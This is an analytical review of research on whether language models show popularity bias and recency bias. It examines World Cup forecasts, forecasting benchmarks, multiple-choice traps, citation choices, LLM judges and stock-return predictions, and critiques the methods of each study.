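*AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026) reports the result that looks most like popularity bias. Ten assistants predicted the whole tournament in advance, and four chose Brazil to win, although Betsson's odds gave Spain and England each a better chance. Two of those four were versions of the same product, Perplexity, and each assistant made only one forecast. The researchers meant web search to be off but couldn't be sure that it was. An assistant with old training data might also have chosen Brazil because it had missed recent results, rather than because Brazil is popular.

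A choice of champion can also make a small disagreement look large. If a model gives France a 17% chance and Spain 16%, it will choose France every time, even though its probabilities nearly match those of a bookmaker who rates Spain slightly higher. The 28 forecasts in LLM-SoccerArena also aren't independent, because they come from seven models, each asked four times under different conditions. The published totals combine closed-book and open-book answers.

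The same models picked the correct group winner 91% of the time. They were unanimous and right in ten of the twelve groups. In the group with Portugal and Colombia, all 28 forecasts chose Portugal, and Colombia won. Portugal is the more famous team, but bookmakers may have favoured it too, in which case this was an ordinary upset.

Wang, Gui and colleagues found another unanimous mistake. All 13 of their systems expected Brazil to reach the semi-finals and England not to, while Betsson gave England a slightly better chance than Brazil of winning the tournament. Title odds needn't rank teams in the same order as their chances of reaching the semi-finals, which depend on the draw. Models in the other studies often included England. Ten of the 28 LLM-SoccerArena forecasts named all four semi-finalists, as did three of the six models tested by Wang, Bian and colleagues.

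### How good AI forecasters were by late 2026

The case for this view is stronger if models forecast well on subjects other than football. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in October 2025 the best model on the benchmark ForecastBench was still behind *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall (p = 0.41) and ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms.

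The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems on newer questions depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

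AI systems have also done well in live contests with people. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August they held five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

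The leading systems usually consist of a general-purpose model and a program that guides it through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes one that cited 212 sources for a single forecast, which took five minutes and cost $8. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models without such a program were about six months behind.

But some of the accuracy on ForecastBench comes from prices that the benchmark supplies. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and the prompt normally includes the platform's probability from ten days before the forecasts are due. For these questions, Dominus (2026, *The Copier Line*) compared 527 entries with the platforms' prices on the due date, which were slightly more accurate than the older prices in the prompts. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the due-date prices, and none did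 reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters and one version of Cassi's system came closest to beating those prices.

ForecastBench also runs its own simpler models on the same questions with and without a price in the prompt. On a scale where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, the typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. So on these questions, the simpler models had learned almost nothing from training that could replace the price. They did much better without a price in football, perhaps because the strength of a national team changes slowly and people write about it constantly. Many questions on prediction platforms, by contrast, are about one-off events.

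### How an accurate model can still be biased

Even a model that scores almost as well as the market could have a crowd bias. If the market's probabilities are exactly right, a model's expected Brier score is higher than the market's by the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities. Suppose a model matches the market except that it gives the more famous team 3 percentage points more in every match and its opponent 3 points less. This raises its expected Brier score by 0.03² + 0.03², or 0.0018.

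That is about the size of the gap between the market and the two best models in Ding and colleagues' study. Random errors of 3 points would produce the same gap, and luck could too, so the score doesn't show whether there was a bias. If teams' chances of winning typically vary by about 20 points around their average, a model with this bias would still have a correlation of about 0.99 with the price, so the correlation wouldn't reveal the bias either. Yet 3 points is about as large as the distortion Levitt found in the odds on visiting favourites in American football.

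A bias towards only a few teams is even easier to miss. If a model had overrated Brazil by 10 percentage points in all five of its matches, and underrated its opponents by the same amount, the model's average Brier score for the tournament would have gone up by only 0.001.

The closed-book forecasts could contain much more bias. Their average Brier score was 0.037 worse than the closing odds' score. If the odds were right and the errors fell equally on the two teams, the models' probabilities for each team were typically off by about 14 percentage points. Some of that error surely came from missing news about injuries and form, but the rest could include a fairly large popularity bias.

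### Testing for popularity bias directly

A *regression*, which estimates how one quantity changes with several others at once, could find such a bias. For the first-named team in each match, a researcher would estimate:

model's probability − implied probability = a + b × popularity gap + c × strength gap + error

The popularity gap is how much more famous the team is than its opponent, which could be measured by how often the two names occur in a training corpus. The strength gap could come from Elo ratings, which rise when a team wins, and by more when the opponent is strong. If *b* is positive, the model gives the more famous of two equally strong teams a better chance than the market does.

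Leaving out strength could give the wrong answer, because famous teams tend to be favourites. An underconfident model might turn every 70% into 65% and every 15% into 20%. Fame wouldn't affect its forecasts, but it would seem biased *against* famous teams. Including the strength gap largely corrects for this.

Comparing the model with the price, and not only with results, helps because results are so noisy. Suppose the model and the price typically differ by 4 percentage points for reasons unrelated to fame. With 104 matches, the estimate of *b* would have a standard error of about 0.4 points for a typical difference in popularity, or about 0.7 if popularity and strength were strongly correlated (0.8). Using results in place of the price would make these errors about eleven times larger, since even a good forecast typically misses a yes-or-no result by about 45 points. The real uncertainty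 would be somewhat higher in both comparisons because the same 48 teams play repeatedly.

The usual way of removing the bookmaker's margin ignores the favourite-longshot bias. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a correction that needs one extra number, estimated from past matches, and finds that it works better than existing regression methods across five bookmakers. The odds may also contain a sentiment bias. If bookmakers give popular teams too low a chance, as they seem to have done in Spain, even a perfect model would have a positive *b*, so a researcher who found one would have to check it against the results of many more matches.

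Neither Ding and colleagues nor LLM-SoccerArena reports this regression, but they have released most of the data for it. Ding and colleagues provide a table with the four models' probabilities and the market's for all 104 matches. LLM-SoccerArena has published its closed-book and open-book forecasts along with the probabilities from the closing odds. Anyone running the regression would only need to add measures of popularity and strength.

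Running the regression separately on the closed-book and open-book forecasts would be especially useful for distinguishing two explanations. If models learn in training to overrate famous teams, as fans do, and then correct this by looking up the odds, *b* should be positive for the closed-book forecasts and smaller for the open-book ones. If models learn to follow the informed price in training, *b* should be close to zero for both.

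## Whether models favour what is mentioned most

Researchers have looked for popularity bias in questions that are easier to check than football forecasts, such as which of two rivers is longer. They have also measured fame directly, by counting how often names occur in a model's training text. Football forecasts haven't yet shown whether models overrate famous teams.

### Counting mentions

Most companies keep their training text private, but the developers of the OLMo models published theirs. Mozafari and colleagues searched all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of it for the names of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products. They then showed two OLMo models pairs of names, asked which was more popular, and used the answers to rank them.

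The table shows rank correlations, which measure how closely two orderings agree. It compares the number of mentions with this ranking for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, and with Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of public interest.

| Names | Model's ranking and mentions | Wikipedia views and mentions |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.795 | 0.755 |
| Most mentioned half | 0.509 | 0.408 |
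| Least mentioned half | 0.308 | 0.101 |

The figures for all 2,000 names are high partly because of how Mozafari and colleagues chose them. From 5,000 names of each kind, they took the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. A ranking that put every common name above every rare one, but was random within each group, would have a correlation of 0.75. The lower rows are therefore more informative, and in those rows too, the model's ranking matched the mentions better than page views did.

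Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the model's judgments follow its training text more closely than they follow popularity in the outside world. That may be true, but all the correlations they report involve the number of mentions, and none is directly between the model's judgments and page views.

Someone asked which of two singers is more popular can reasonably choose the one they have heard of more often, and a model that does the same is using good evidence. Popularity bias can only show up when the question is about something else, such as which singer is older, and the model still favours the more famous one.

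### Famous names in simple comparisons

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, researchers asked ten models to compare pairs of rivers, cities, buildings and other things by size. Separately, they asked the models for the numbers, such as each river's length. The models often said one river was longer but gave a greater length for the other. They would have answered more comparisons correctly if they had always followed their own numbers.

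To measure the effect of fame, the researchers selected comparisons in which the more famous item was larger exactly half the time. They also balanced the order of the names, how closely each name is associated with words like "longest", and whether the model's own numbers gave the right answer. Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more famous item was larger. A model that was right 50% of the time when the more famous item was smaller would therefore be right 55% to 62.5% of the time when it was larger.

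The order of the names mattered more. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it chose more often. Larger models tended to give answers that matched their own numerical estimates when those estimates were accurate, while the smallest models relied on shortcuts even when they could produce accurate figures.

Letting three Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and almost eliminated the effect of fame in the two larger ones. All ten models in the study were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and today's leading models usually reason before answering, so the leading models may rarely make this mistake.

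Fame can also affect whether a model accepts a fact. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, asked OLMo models whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and whether Raul has a sibling named Diego. The two questions are logically equivalent, but one model answered yes only to the first.

They repeated this with thousands of facts and counted how often each name occurred in the training text. One set contained 1,005 marriages between a person with at least 100,000 mentions and a person with fewer than 1,000. The 32-billion-parameter model confirmed 70.9% of these marriages when the question named the famous spouse first, and 45.0% when it named the obscure spouse first. When both people had at least 100,000 mentions, the order made no significant difference (66.6% and 67.3%). For countries and regions that border each other, the order made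 little difference even when one name was rare.

He and colleagues suspect that the gap arises because famous names are usually the subject of a sentence and so come first. A model would then have been trained on many sentences that put Diego before Raul and few that put Raul first. However, all the facts in the test were true, so the model may instead answer "yes" more readily when a question starts with a famous name, whether or not the marriage is real. Adding false marriages to the test would distinguish these explanations.

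Both studies are a reason to ask about each match twice when testing football forecasts, with a different team first each time. Neither study tested people on the same questions or changed the training text, so neither shows that the models inherited a human error.

### When fame is a good clue

The researchers behind *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* also checked how often the more famous item really was the larger one.

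| Comparison | More famous item is larger |
|---|---|
| Countries by population | 68% |
| Stadiums by capacity | 65% |
| Cities by population | 63% |
| Rivers by length | 61% |
| Mountains by height | 56% |
| Buildings by height | 50% |
| Chemical elements by atomic number | 24% |

Fame is a fairly good clue for countries but useless for buildings. For chemical elements it is misleading, because the best-known ones, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, are light. The figure for mountains is lower than Everest might suggest, perhaps because the researchers started with the most famous items of each kind. Fame would probably be a better clue for comparing Everest with an obscure hill.

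The weight a model should give to fame also depends on what else it knows. Suppose its population figures correctly identify the larger of two countries 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to fame. The odds that the figures are right are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The odds that the more famous country is larger are 68 to 32, or 2.13. If the two clues disagree, dividing the first odds by the second gives odds of 1.10 in favour of the figures. That is only a 52% chance that they are right, so the model should be almost undecided.

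If the model's population figures were right 95% of the time, the same calculation would give them a 90% chance of being right when fame disagreed. For buildings, fame would make no difference, so figures that were right 70% of the time would still have a 70% chance of being right. Choosing the famous country is therefore sensible for a model that knows little about population, and a model shows popularity bias only if it gives fame more weight than this calculation does. Betting odds already reflect a famous football team's strength, so a forecaster who knows the odds should give the team's fame little or no extra weight.

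### Questions with famous wrong answers

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* introduced PopMCQ, a set of 12,210 multiple-choice questions designed to test whether models choose popular answers over correct ones. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers measured every answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They made several versions of each question, with the same right answer but different wrong ones. In the baseline, they chose three wrong answers at random. In the "popular trap", all three were more popular than the right answer. On one question, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois instead of the right answer, the less famous Marie de' Medici.

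Several of the most striking results follow from the design of the trap questions. The researchers report that 99.8% of the models' errors on one set of these questions were answers more popular than the right one. But every wrong answer is meant to be more popular than the right one, so a model that chose at random would get the same result. The researchers also write in the abstract that models choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time. That figure comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which got 69% of those trap questions wrong, so it mostly restates the model's error rate.

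The researchers' main measure of bias is the correlation between being right and choosing a popular answer, which averaged −0.88 in the trap. If the right answer always had a popularity of 0.2 and the wrong ones had 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, a model that guessed at random would score about −0.77. A model that knew half the answers and guessed evenly among the wrong options on the rest would score about −0.93. The second model would look more biased because it knows more, even though neither model prefers popular answers.

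Changes in accuracy are more informative because the design does not guarantee them. The table gives results for MuSiQue, a set of 874 questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Popular trap accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% |
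| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% |

The smaller models did about as well or slightly better when the wrong answers were famous. On EntityQuestions, which makes up more than three-quarters of the benchmark, the average accuracy of the 22 small and medium-sized models rose from 44.9% to 51.0%. If these models strongly favoured famous names, famous wrong answers should have lowered their accuracy. The researchers suggest that very famous names can be easier to rule out. London, for example, is an obviously wrong answer to a question about a village.

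All five of the stronger models that the researchers tested lost at least 5.6 percentage points, too large a drop to be luck with 874 questions. This is the best evidence of popularity bias in PopMCQ, though newer models have since replaced these five. But the popular wrong answers may also have been more convincing for other reasons. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of each wrong answer, and its ratings rose slightly with popularity (a correlation of about 0.2). The researchers consider this too weak to matter, but the trap uses the most popular wrong answers available, so they were probably a little more plausible than the random ones.

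In another version of the questions, the right answer was "None of the above", and the other options were one very popular name and two unpopular ones. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time, the two unpopular names about 27% of the time each, and "None of the above" only 11% of the time. The popular name was therefore chosen more often than either unpopular one, but not by much. The researchers emphasize that it was chosen three times as often as "None of the above", but that larger gap partly reflects a general reluctance to choose "None of the above".

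### Marking down popular answers

The researchers also propose a correction called PopDebias, which doesn't require retraining the model. It takes the probability the model gives each option and multiplies it by a weight that is lower for more popular options:

weight = 1 − *b* × (option's popularity ÷ highest popularity among the options)

The number *b* is the estimated strength of the bias. PopDebias calculates it for each question from the popularity of the options and the model's confidence, using a rule fitted to about a tenth of the questions and their answers. In the researchers' example, *b* is 0.732.

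| Option | Popularity | Model's probability | Weight | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.268 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.131 |
| C (right answer) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.144 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.682 | 0.102 |

The model originally ranked A first, but C ranks first after the correction. PopDebias then rescales the results to add up to one and moves them closer to 25% each. This lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change the order.

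In the trap, where the right answer is always the least popular option, PopDebias raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%. Someone who knew nothing about the questions could score 100% by always choosing the option with the fewest page views. PopDebias partly applies the same rule, so the gain doesn't show that it removed a bias.

The researchers tested PopDebias on a "reverse" version of the questions, in which the most popular answer is the right one. Accuracy rose slightly, from 43.3% to 45.8%. They conclude that PopDebias corrects the models only when the most popular answer is wrong.

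But PopDebias can't improve accuracy on a question where the right answer is the most popular. It gives the most popular option the lowest weight, so if the model already prefers a wrong answer, the correction can only widen that answer's lead over the right one. The improvement must have come from questions that weren't really reversed. When a question had too few unpopular wrong answers, the researchers used the baseline version instead, which seems to have happened often. On the reversed MuSiQue questions, the models' choices were slightly more popular, on average, than the right answers, which would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular option.

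The gain on baseline questions, from 42.5% to 49.6%, is more relevant to ordinary use, but it too depends on how the researchers built the benchmark. They asked GPT-4o to write wrong answers and make only about a quarter of them obscure, while the right answers tend to be obscure. Marking down famous names will help on such a quiz even if the model has no bias. The same correction could make the model less accurate on a quiz where the right answers were mostly famous. To find out whether PopDebias is useful, researchers would need to report its results separately for questions that were truly reversed.

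Warning the models that popular options might be wrong had little effect. Llama-3-8B's accuracy in the trap rose by 2.8 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 4.2.

### Famous papers

Choosing which papers to cite is a matter of judgment, and models clearly favour famous ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references written by ten models and confirmed which of the papers exist. The median citation count of the confirmed papers ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, while the median paper in the fields studied had between 50 and 100 citations.

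The researchers call models' preference for famous papers popularity bias, but people also cite famous papers more often. Suppose a field has nine papers with 10 citations each and one with 910. The median paper has 10 citations, yet 91% of all citations are to the famous one. A model that chose references exactly as people do would usually cite that paper too, so the median citation count of its references would be 910. To show that models exaggerate the human preference, we need to compare their references with those that people choose.

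*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarizes research closer to this question. In experiments by Algaba and colleagues, models writing reference lists strongly favoured papers that were highly cited, recent and from prestigious journals or conferences. The paper describes this as amplifying human habits, but also reports that biases involving authors' gender, ethnicity and country were weaker in the models' lists than in real ones.

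The preference for recent papers may not be general either. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT wrote literature reviews in environmental science and favoured older papers. Both studies found a preference for highly cited work.

### Large companies

The evidence about companies is weaker than it is usually made out to be. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling shares in each of 427 large American companies. Each argument for buying came with a predicted 5% rise in the price, and each argument for selling with a predicted 5% fall. The researchers made each model choose "buy" or "sell" ten times for each company.

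In one study, most models preferred the largest companies. DeepSeek-V3's preference score averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. GPT-4.1's averages were 0.43 and 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, the score is the difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" answers, ignoring its sign, divided by ten. A model that answers "buy" nine times and "sell" once scores 0.8, as does a model that does the reverse. A high score therefore means only that the model keeps giving the same answer. DeepSeek-V3's answers were more consistent for the largest companies, but the scores can't show whether it favoured buying them.

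Lee and colleagues suggest that the models give firmer answers about large companies because the training text contains more about them. That is a reasonable explanation for consistent answers, but it doesn't imply that the answers are favourable. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) mentions a separate study of Qwen models in which confidence also varied with company size.

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) repeats the claim that models favour large companies. It also cites a contrary result, in which models trained in the United States made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese companies. Their training text presumably mentions Chinese companies less often than American ones, so more mentions don't always lead to more favourable forecasts.

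### What most people supposedly think

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. A statement that most people prefer one answer might influence the verdict. This differs from the other kinds of popularity because the information comes from the prompt, so a supposed majority could sway a model even if its training text never mentioned either answer.

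Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this on 439 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. In one test, they added a sentence claiming that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse answer. In another, they labelled the worse answer as coming from a famous recent model and the better one as coming from an old, weak model, although the judges had been told to ignore names.

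A judge may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted these random changes. If 12% of verdicts changed after they added the claim, and 2% changed when they repeated the original prompt, the effect would be 10 percentage points. They called a judge biased only if the effect was clearly above 5 points.

One study compared ordinary language models with eight *typed decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Several of the decision models favoured the supposed majority or the famous name. Across all the biases tested, the decision models were more biased than the ordinary language models released in 2026, despite giving well-calibrated probabilities.

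A real majority can be good evidence, so a judge isn't necessarily wrong to give it some weight. In these tests the majority was always invented and always on the wrong side, so any influence it had made the verdicts worse. The results show that some judges trust an unsupported claim, but they don't show whether those judges would give too much weight to a real vote. The right weight would depend on how often the majority is correct on that kind of question, and a majority that shares one misconception should count for much less than its size suggests.

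Reasoning seems to help models resist majority opinion, though not always. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models better resisted every bias it tested, including majority opinion, when they reasoned before giving a verdict. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models resisted false majorities better than ordinary models on factual questions, but only about as well on questions about which answer people would prefer. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model at the time, became much less accurate on some of the preference questions when shown a false majority. In its written reasoning, it often assessed the answers independently at first, then gradually changed its criteria until they supported the majority.

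## Whether models overweight the latest news

Recent news, like fame, is often a good clue, so researchers can't measure recency bias until they know how much weight the latest information should get.

When we know how reliable a report is, Bayes' rule gives the right weight. Suppose regulators block 10% of mergers of a certain kind, and a newspaper reports that they will probably block the latest one. In the past, such reports appeared before 60% of the mergers that regulators blocked and 15% of those they allowed. The rule multiplies the original odds by the ratio of those two percentages:

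odds of a block = (10 ÷ 90) × (60 ÷ 15) = 0.44

The report should roughly triple the forecaster's estimate, to 31%, so the merger will still probably go ahead. A forecaster who jumps to 60% has overweighted the news, because that estimate would be right only if such reports were 13.5 times as common before blocked mergers as before allowed ones, and they are only 4 times as common. Moving only to 15% would underweight it. Forecasters can also overweight news when it is repeated. If a second newspaper copies the first, its article adds no information, but a forecaster who treats it as independent will multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 64%.

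Models can sometimes do this calculation when a question states all the numbers. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models classic psychology questions, including one that tests whether people neglect base rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually answered it correctly, while Claude 3 Opus sometimes gave a wrong estimate that differed from the usual human mistake. But models may have seen such textbook questions in training, and real news reports don't come with reliability figures.

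### Forecasts with and without news

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction platforms. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
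| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

News raised accuracy in finance and sports and lowered it in technology and entertainment, while overall accuracy hardly changed (64% without news and 62% with it). Each category has only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy in that category by 4 percentage points. The models also answered the same questions, so one misleading set of articles could lower all four models' scores. GPT-5, the newest of the four, got 99 questions right with news and 94 without, and its accuracy didn't fall in any category.

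Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some of these can't be right. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If a model's probability is on the same side of 50% as its answer, the squared error is at most 0.25 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. The worst possible score with 88% accuracy is therefore 0.34. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers probably sometimes scored confidence in a "no" as the probability of "yes". A correct "no" with 85% confidence would then get a squared error of 0.72 instead of 0.02.

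Researchers attribute some of the models' mistakes to recency bias, based on reading the models' written reasoning. Their example is a question from June 11, 2025, about whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model put the chance at 34%. After reading that the index had recently returned to 6,000, the model raised its estimate to 54%, but the index fell short of 6,050.

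But without the news, the model had no information about the index's current level. In its reasoning, it estimated a chance of about 10% if the index was at 5,800 and 50–65% if it had already reached 6,000. The news put the index near 6,000, so those estimates implied a forecast of roughly 54%. That forecast looks too high, because if the index typically moves by about 1% a day, the chance of a rise of more than 0.8% over two days is about 29%. But the model had already overestimated this chance before it received any news, so the example is weak evidence of recency bias.

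Karkar and Chopra call another mistake "rumour overweighting". The question, from April 11, 2025, was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. They write that the model switched from a correct "no" to "yes" after reading headlines from late April and May, which shouldn't have been in the prompt. But in the full responses they reproduce, the model answered "no" both times, though its probability of "yes" rose from 12% to 42%. Some of the news reported that the tariff was already 145%, so a large rise was reasonable.

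They also describe "definition drift", in which the news changes what a model takes the question to mean. When they asked about applications to MATS, an academic programme, the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered a question about trucks. This error came from the search and had little to do with how recent the articles were.

Comparing forecasts made with and without news can show whether the news helped, but not how much weight a model gives an article for being recent, because the articles also bring new facts, rumours and irrelevant material. Newer articles may well be better on average. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that models forecast better with articles from one news service than from another, mostly because the first service's articles were newer. Articles several years old often confused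 the models, even when the prompt included their dates.

### How much weight models give to past returns

Researchers can measure this more directly with share prices, by estimating how much weight a model gives to recent returns and comparing it with the weight that best predicts the next return. Investors tend to expect recent gains and losses to continue, but over a week or a month, returns are slightly more likely to reverse than to continue.

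*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4o with people in contests who ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do the following week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks from their returns over the previous 12 weeks, without company names. It gave the latest week's return more than ten times as much weight as the return from the week before, while people gave it about three times as much. The stocks' actual returns tended to reverse, so people and the model were wrong in the same direction.

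A ranking shows whether a forecaster favors recent winners but not by how much. A model that predicts an extra 0.01% gain for last week's winner will rank the stocks in the same order as one that predicts an extra 10%. GPT-4o was also given only past returns, while people could read about the companies. The two were only partly alike, since people reacted more strongly to losses than to gains, whereas GPT-4o reacted most strongly to recent gains.

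Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, avoided the problem with rankings by asking for a number. They gave Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns for S&P 500 companies and asked it to forecast the next month's return. The table compares the weights that the model's forecasts placed on past returns with the weights that best fit actual returns from 2016 to 2024.

| Return from | Weight in the model's forecast | Weight in the actual next return |
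|---|---|---|
| Latest month | +0.394 | −0.048 |
| One month earlier | +0.111 | −0.020 |
| Two months earlier | +0.035 | −0.026 |

Suppose one stock rose by 10 percentage points more than another last month, and their earlier returns were identical. The model would predict that the first stock will do 3.9 points better than the second next month, but in actual returns it would do about 0.5 points worse on average. That reversal is small enough to be chance, but the right weight on last month's return is clearly far below the model's 0.39. This is the strongest evidence that a model overweights recent data, though it covers only one model and one kind of forecast.

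Prompts that contain only numbers can't show how models weigh a news story. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) gave typed decision models real news about S&P 500 companies, with the names removed, and fixed their analysis before looking at the 2026 results. For news published before the market opened, three commercial models' readings correlated at about 0.075 with the price change from the previous close to the open, and at about zero with the change during the rest of the day.

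By the time trading opened, that morning's news should have had almost no weight in a forecast of the day's trading. A forecaster who read good news at 9:15 and therefore expected the shares to rise after the open was giving it too much weight, even if they had understood it perfectly. The models also failed to identify whether the market had overreacted or underreacted to a story.

### When the right weight is known

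Researchers know how much weight the latest value should get when they generate the data themselves. In one common design, each value in a series is a fixed share of the previous value plus a random shock. If this share, called the *persistence*, is 0.4 and the latest value is 20, the best forecast of the next value is 8. Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) found that people forecast as if persistence were higher than it is, especially when it is low.

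Bini and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models, showing them charts of the series. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the latest value about the right weight when forecasting one step ahead. Three models that the researchers class as smaller, including GPT-4o, gave it too much weight and made the largest errors when persistence was low, as people do. The larger models forecast worse when told about the process behind the series, although the same information had made no difference to people.

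The larger models also seemed to overestimate persistence when they forecast five steps ahead, but the measure can make a tiny error look large. In a five-step forecast, the right weight for the latest value is the persistence raised to the fifth power. If the true persistence is zero and a model gives the latest value a weight of only 3%, its implied persistence is about 0.5, because 0.5⁵ is about 0.03.

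Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-32B but measured overreaction from how it revised its forecasts. When persistence was zero, each upward revision of 10 points left the new forecast 4.6 points too high on average. A model that always repeated the latest value would be about 5 points too high, but so would a model that picked its forecasts at random. The best forecast was zero every time, so Qwen's forecasts moved too much, but this measure can't show that the latest value was the cause. The prompt also had Qwen predict the change from the latest value instead of the next value, which may have encouraged it to stay close to the latest value.

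Models can also give new data too little weight. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini forecast weekly demand from the previous 30 weeks. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each forecasting error when making the next forecast. With a weight of 0.3, for example, a forecaster who underestimates demand by 10 units raises the next forecast by 3 units.

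| Demand | Best weight | Models' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Unstable | 0.94 | 0.20 to 0.33 |

The models reacted to random noise when demand was stable and reacted far too little when demand was shifting. Earlier research had proposed the same pattern for human managers. The pattern suggests that the models put a moderate weight on the latest data and adjusted it too little to the situation. This would look like recency bias on stock returns, where the right weight is close to zero, and like underreaction on a series that changes quickly.

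*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates newer models than those in the demand and chart experiments. The models estimated economic figures shortly before their official release. All four AI agents had trouble when a figure sharply reversed from one month to the next. Overweighting the previous month would cause this, but a reversal is also hard to predict for anyone who makes reasonable use of the trend. One agent, based on Qwen3-235B, also made mistakes because it relied on outdated figures.

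### A habit from training or a reaction to the prompt

A model could learn in pretraining to favour recent information, or it could just react to the prompt. Closed-book questions can detect a learned preference because the prompt supplies no news. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) asked four base models who holds particular positions, such as head of state or chief executive, using 8,746 cases in which one person had replaced another since 2010. The models slightly favoured older information, preferring the earlier holder in 53–54% of cases.

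Sometimes the model may never have learned the newer name. But when it had learned the newer name and still preferred the old one, adding a date to the question made it give the newer name 61–81% of the time. Hossain and colleagues suggest that models may favor older facts over newer ones because the older ones occur more often in the training text, though they didn't count how often each appeared.

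Changing the dates on documents tests whether models react to dates in the prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models, all released by 2024, sort 100 search results by relevance. The researchers then added invented dates, from 1926 for the top result to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models sort the results again. The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the set of searches.

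Reversing the whole list would have moved the top ten forward by 90 years, so the dates had a modest effect. Even that may be an overestimate, because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates, and any change in which results it included would have made it newer, whatever the reason.

Fang and colleagues also had four of the models choose between passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025. On average, the models switched to the passage dated 2025 in 9% to 25% of pairs. But the researchers didn't check whether the models also switched when the chosen passage got the newer date, so some models may have been reacting to any change in the text rather than to the dates. Neither test can show whether a preference for new dates came from pretraining, and Fang and colleagues leave that question open.

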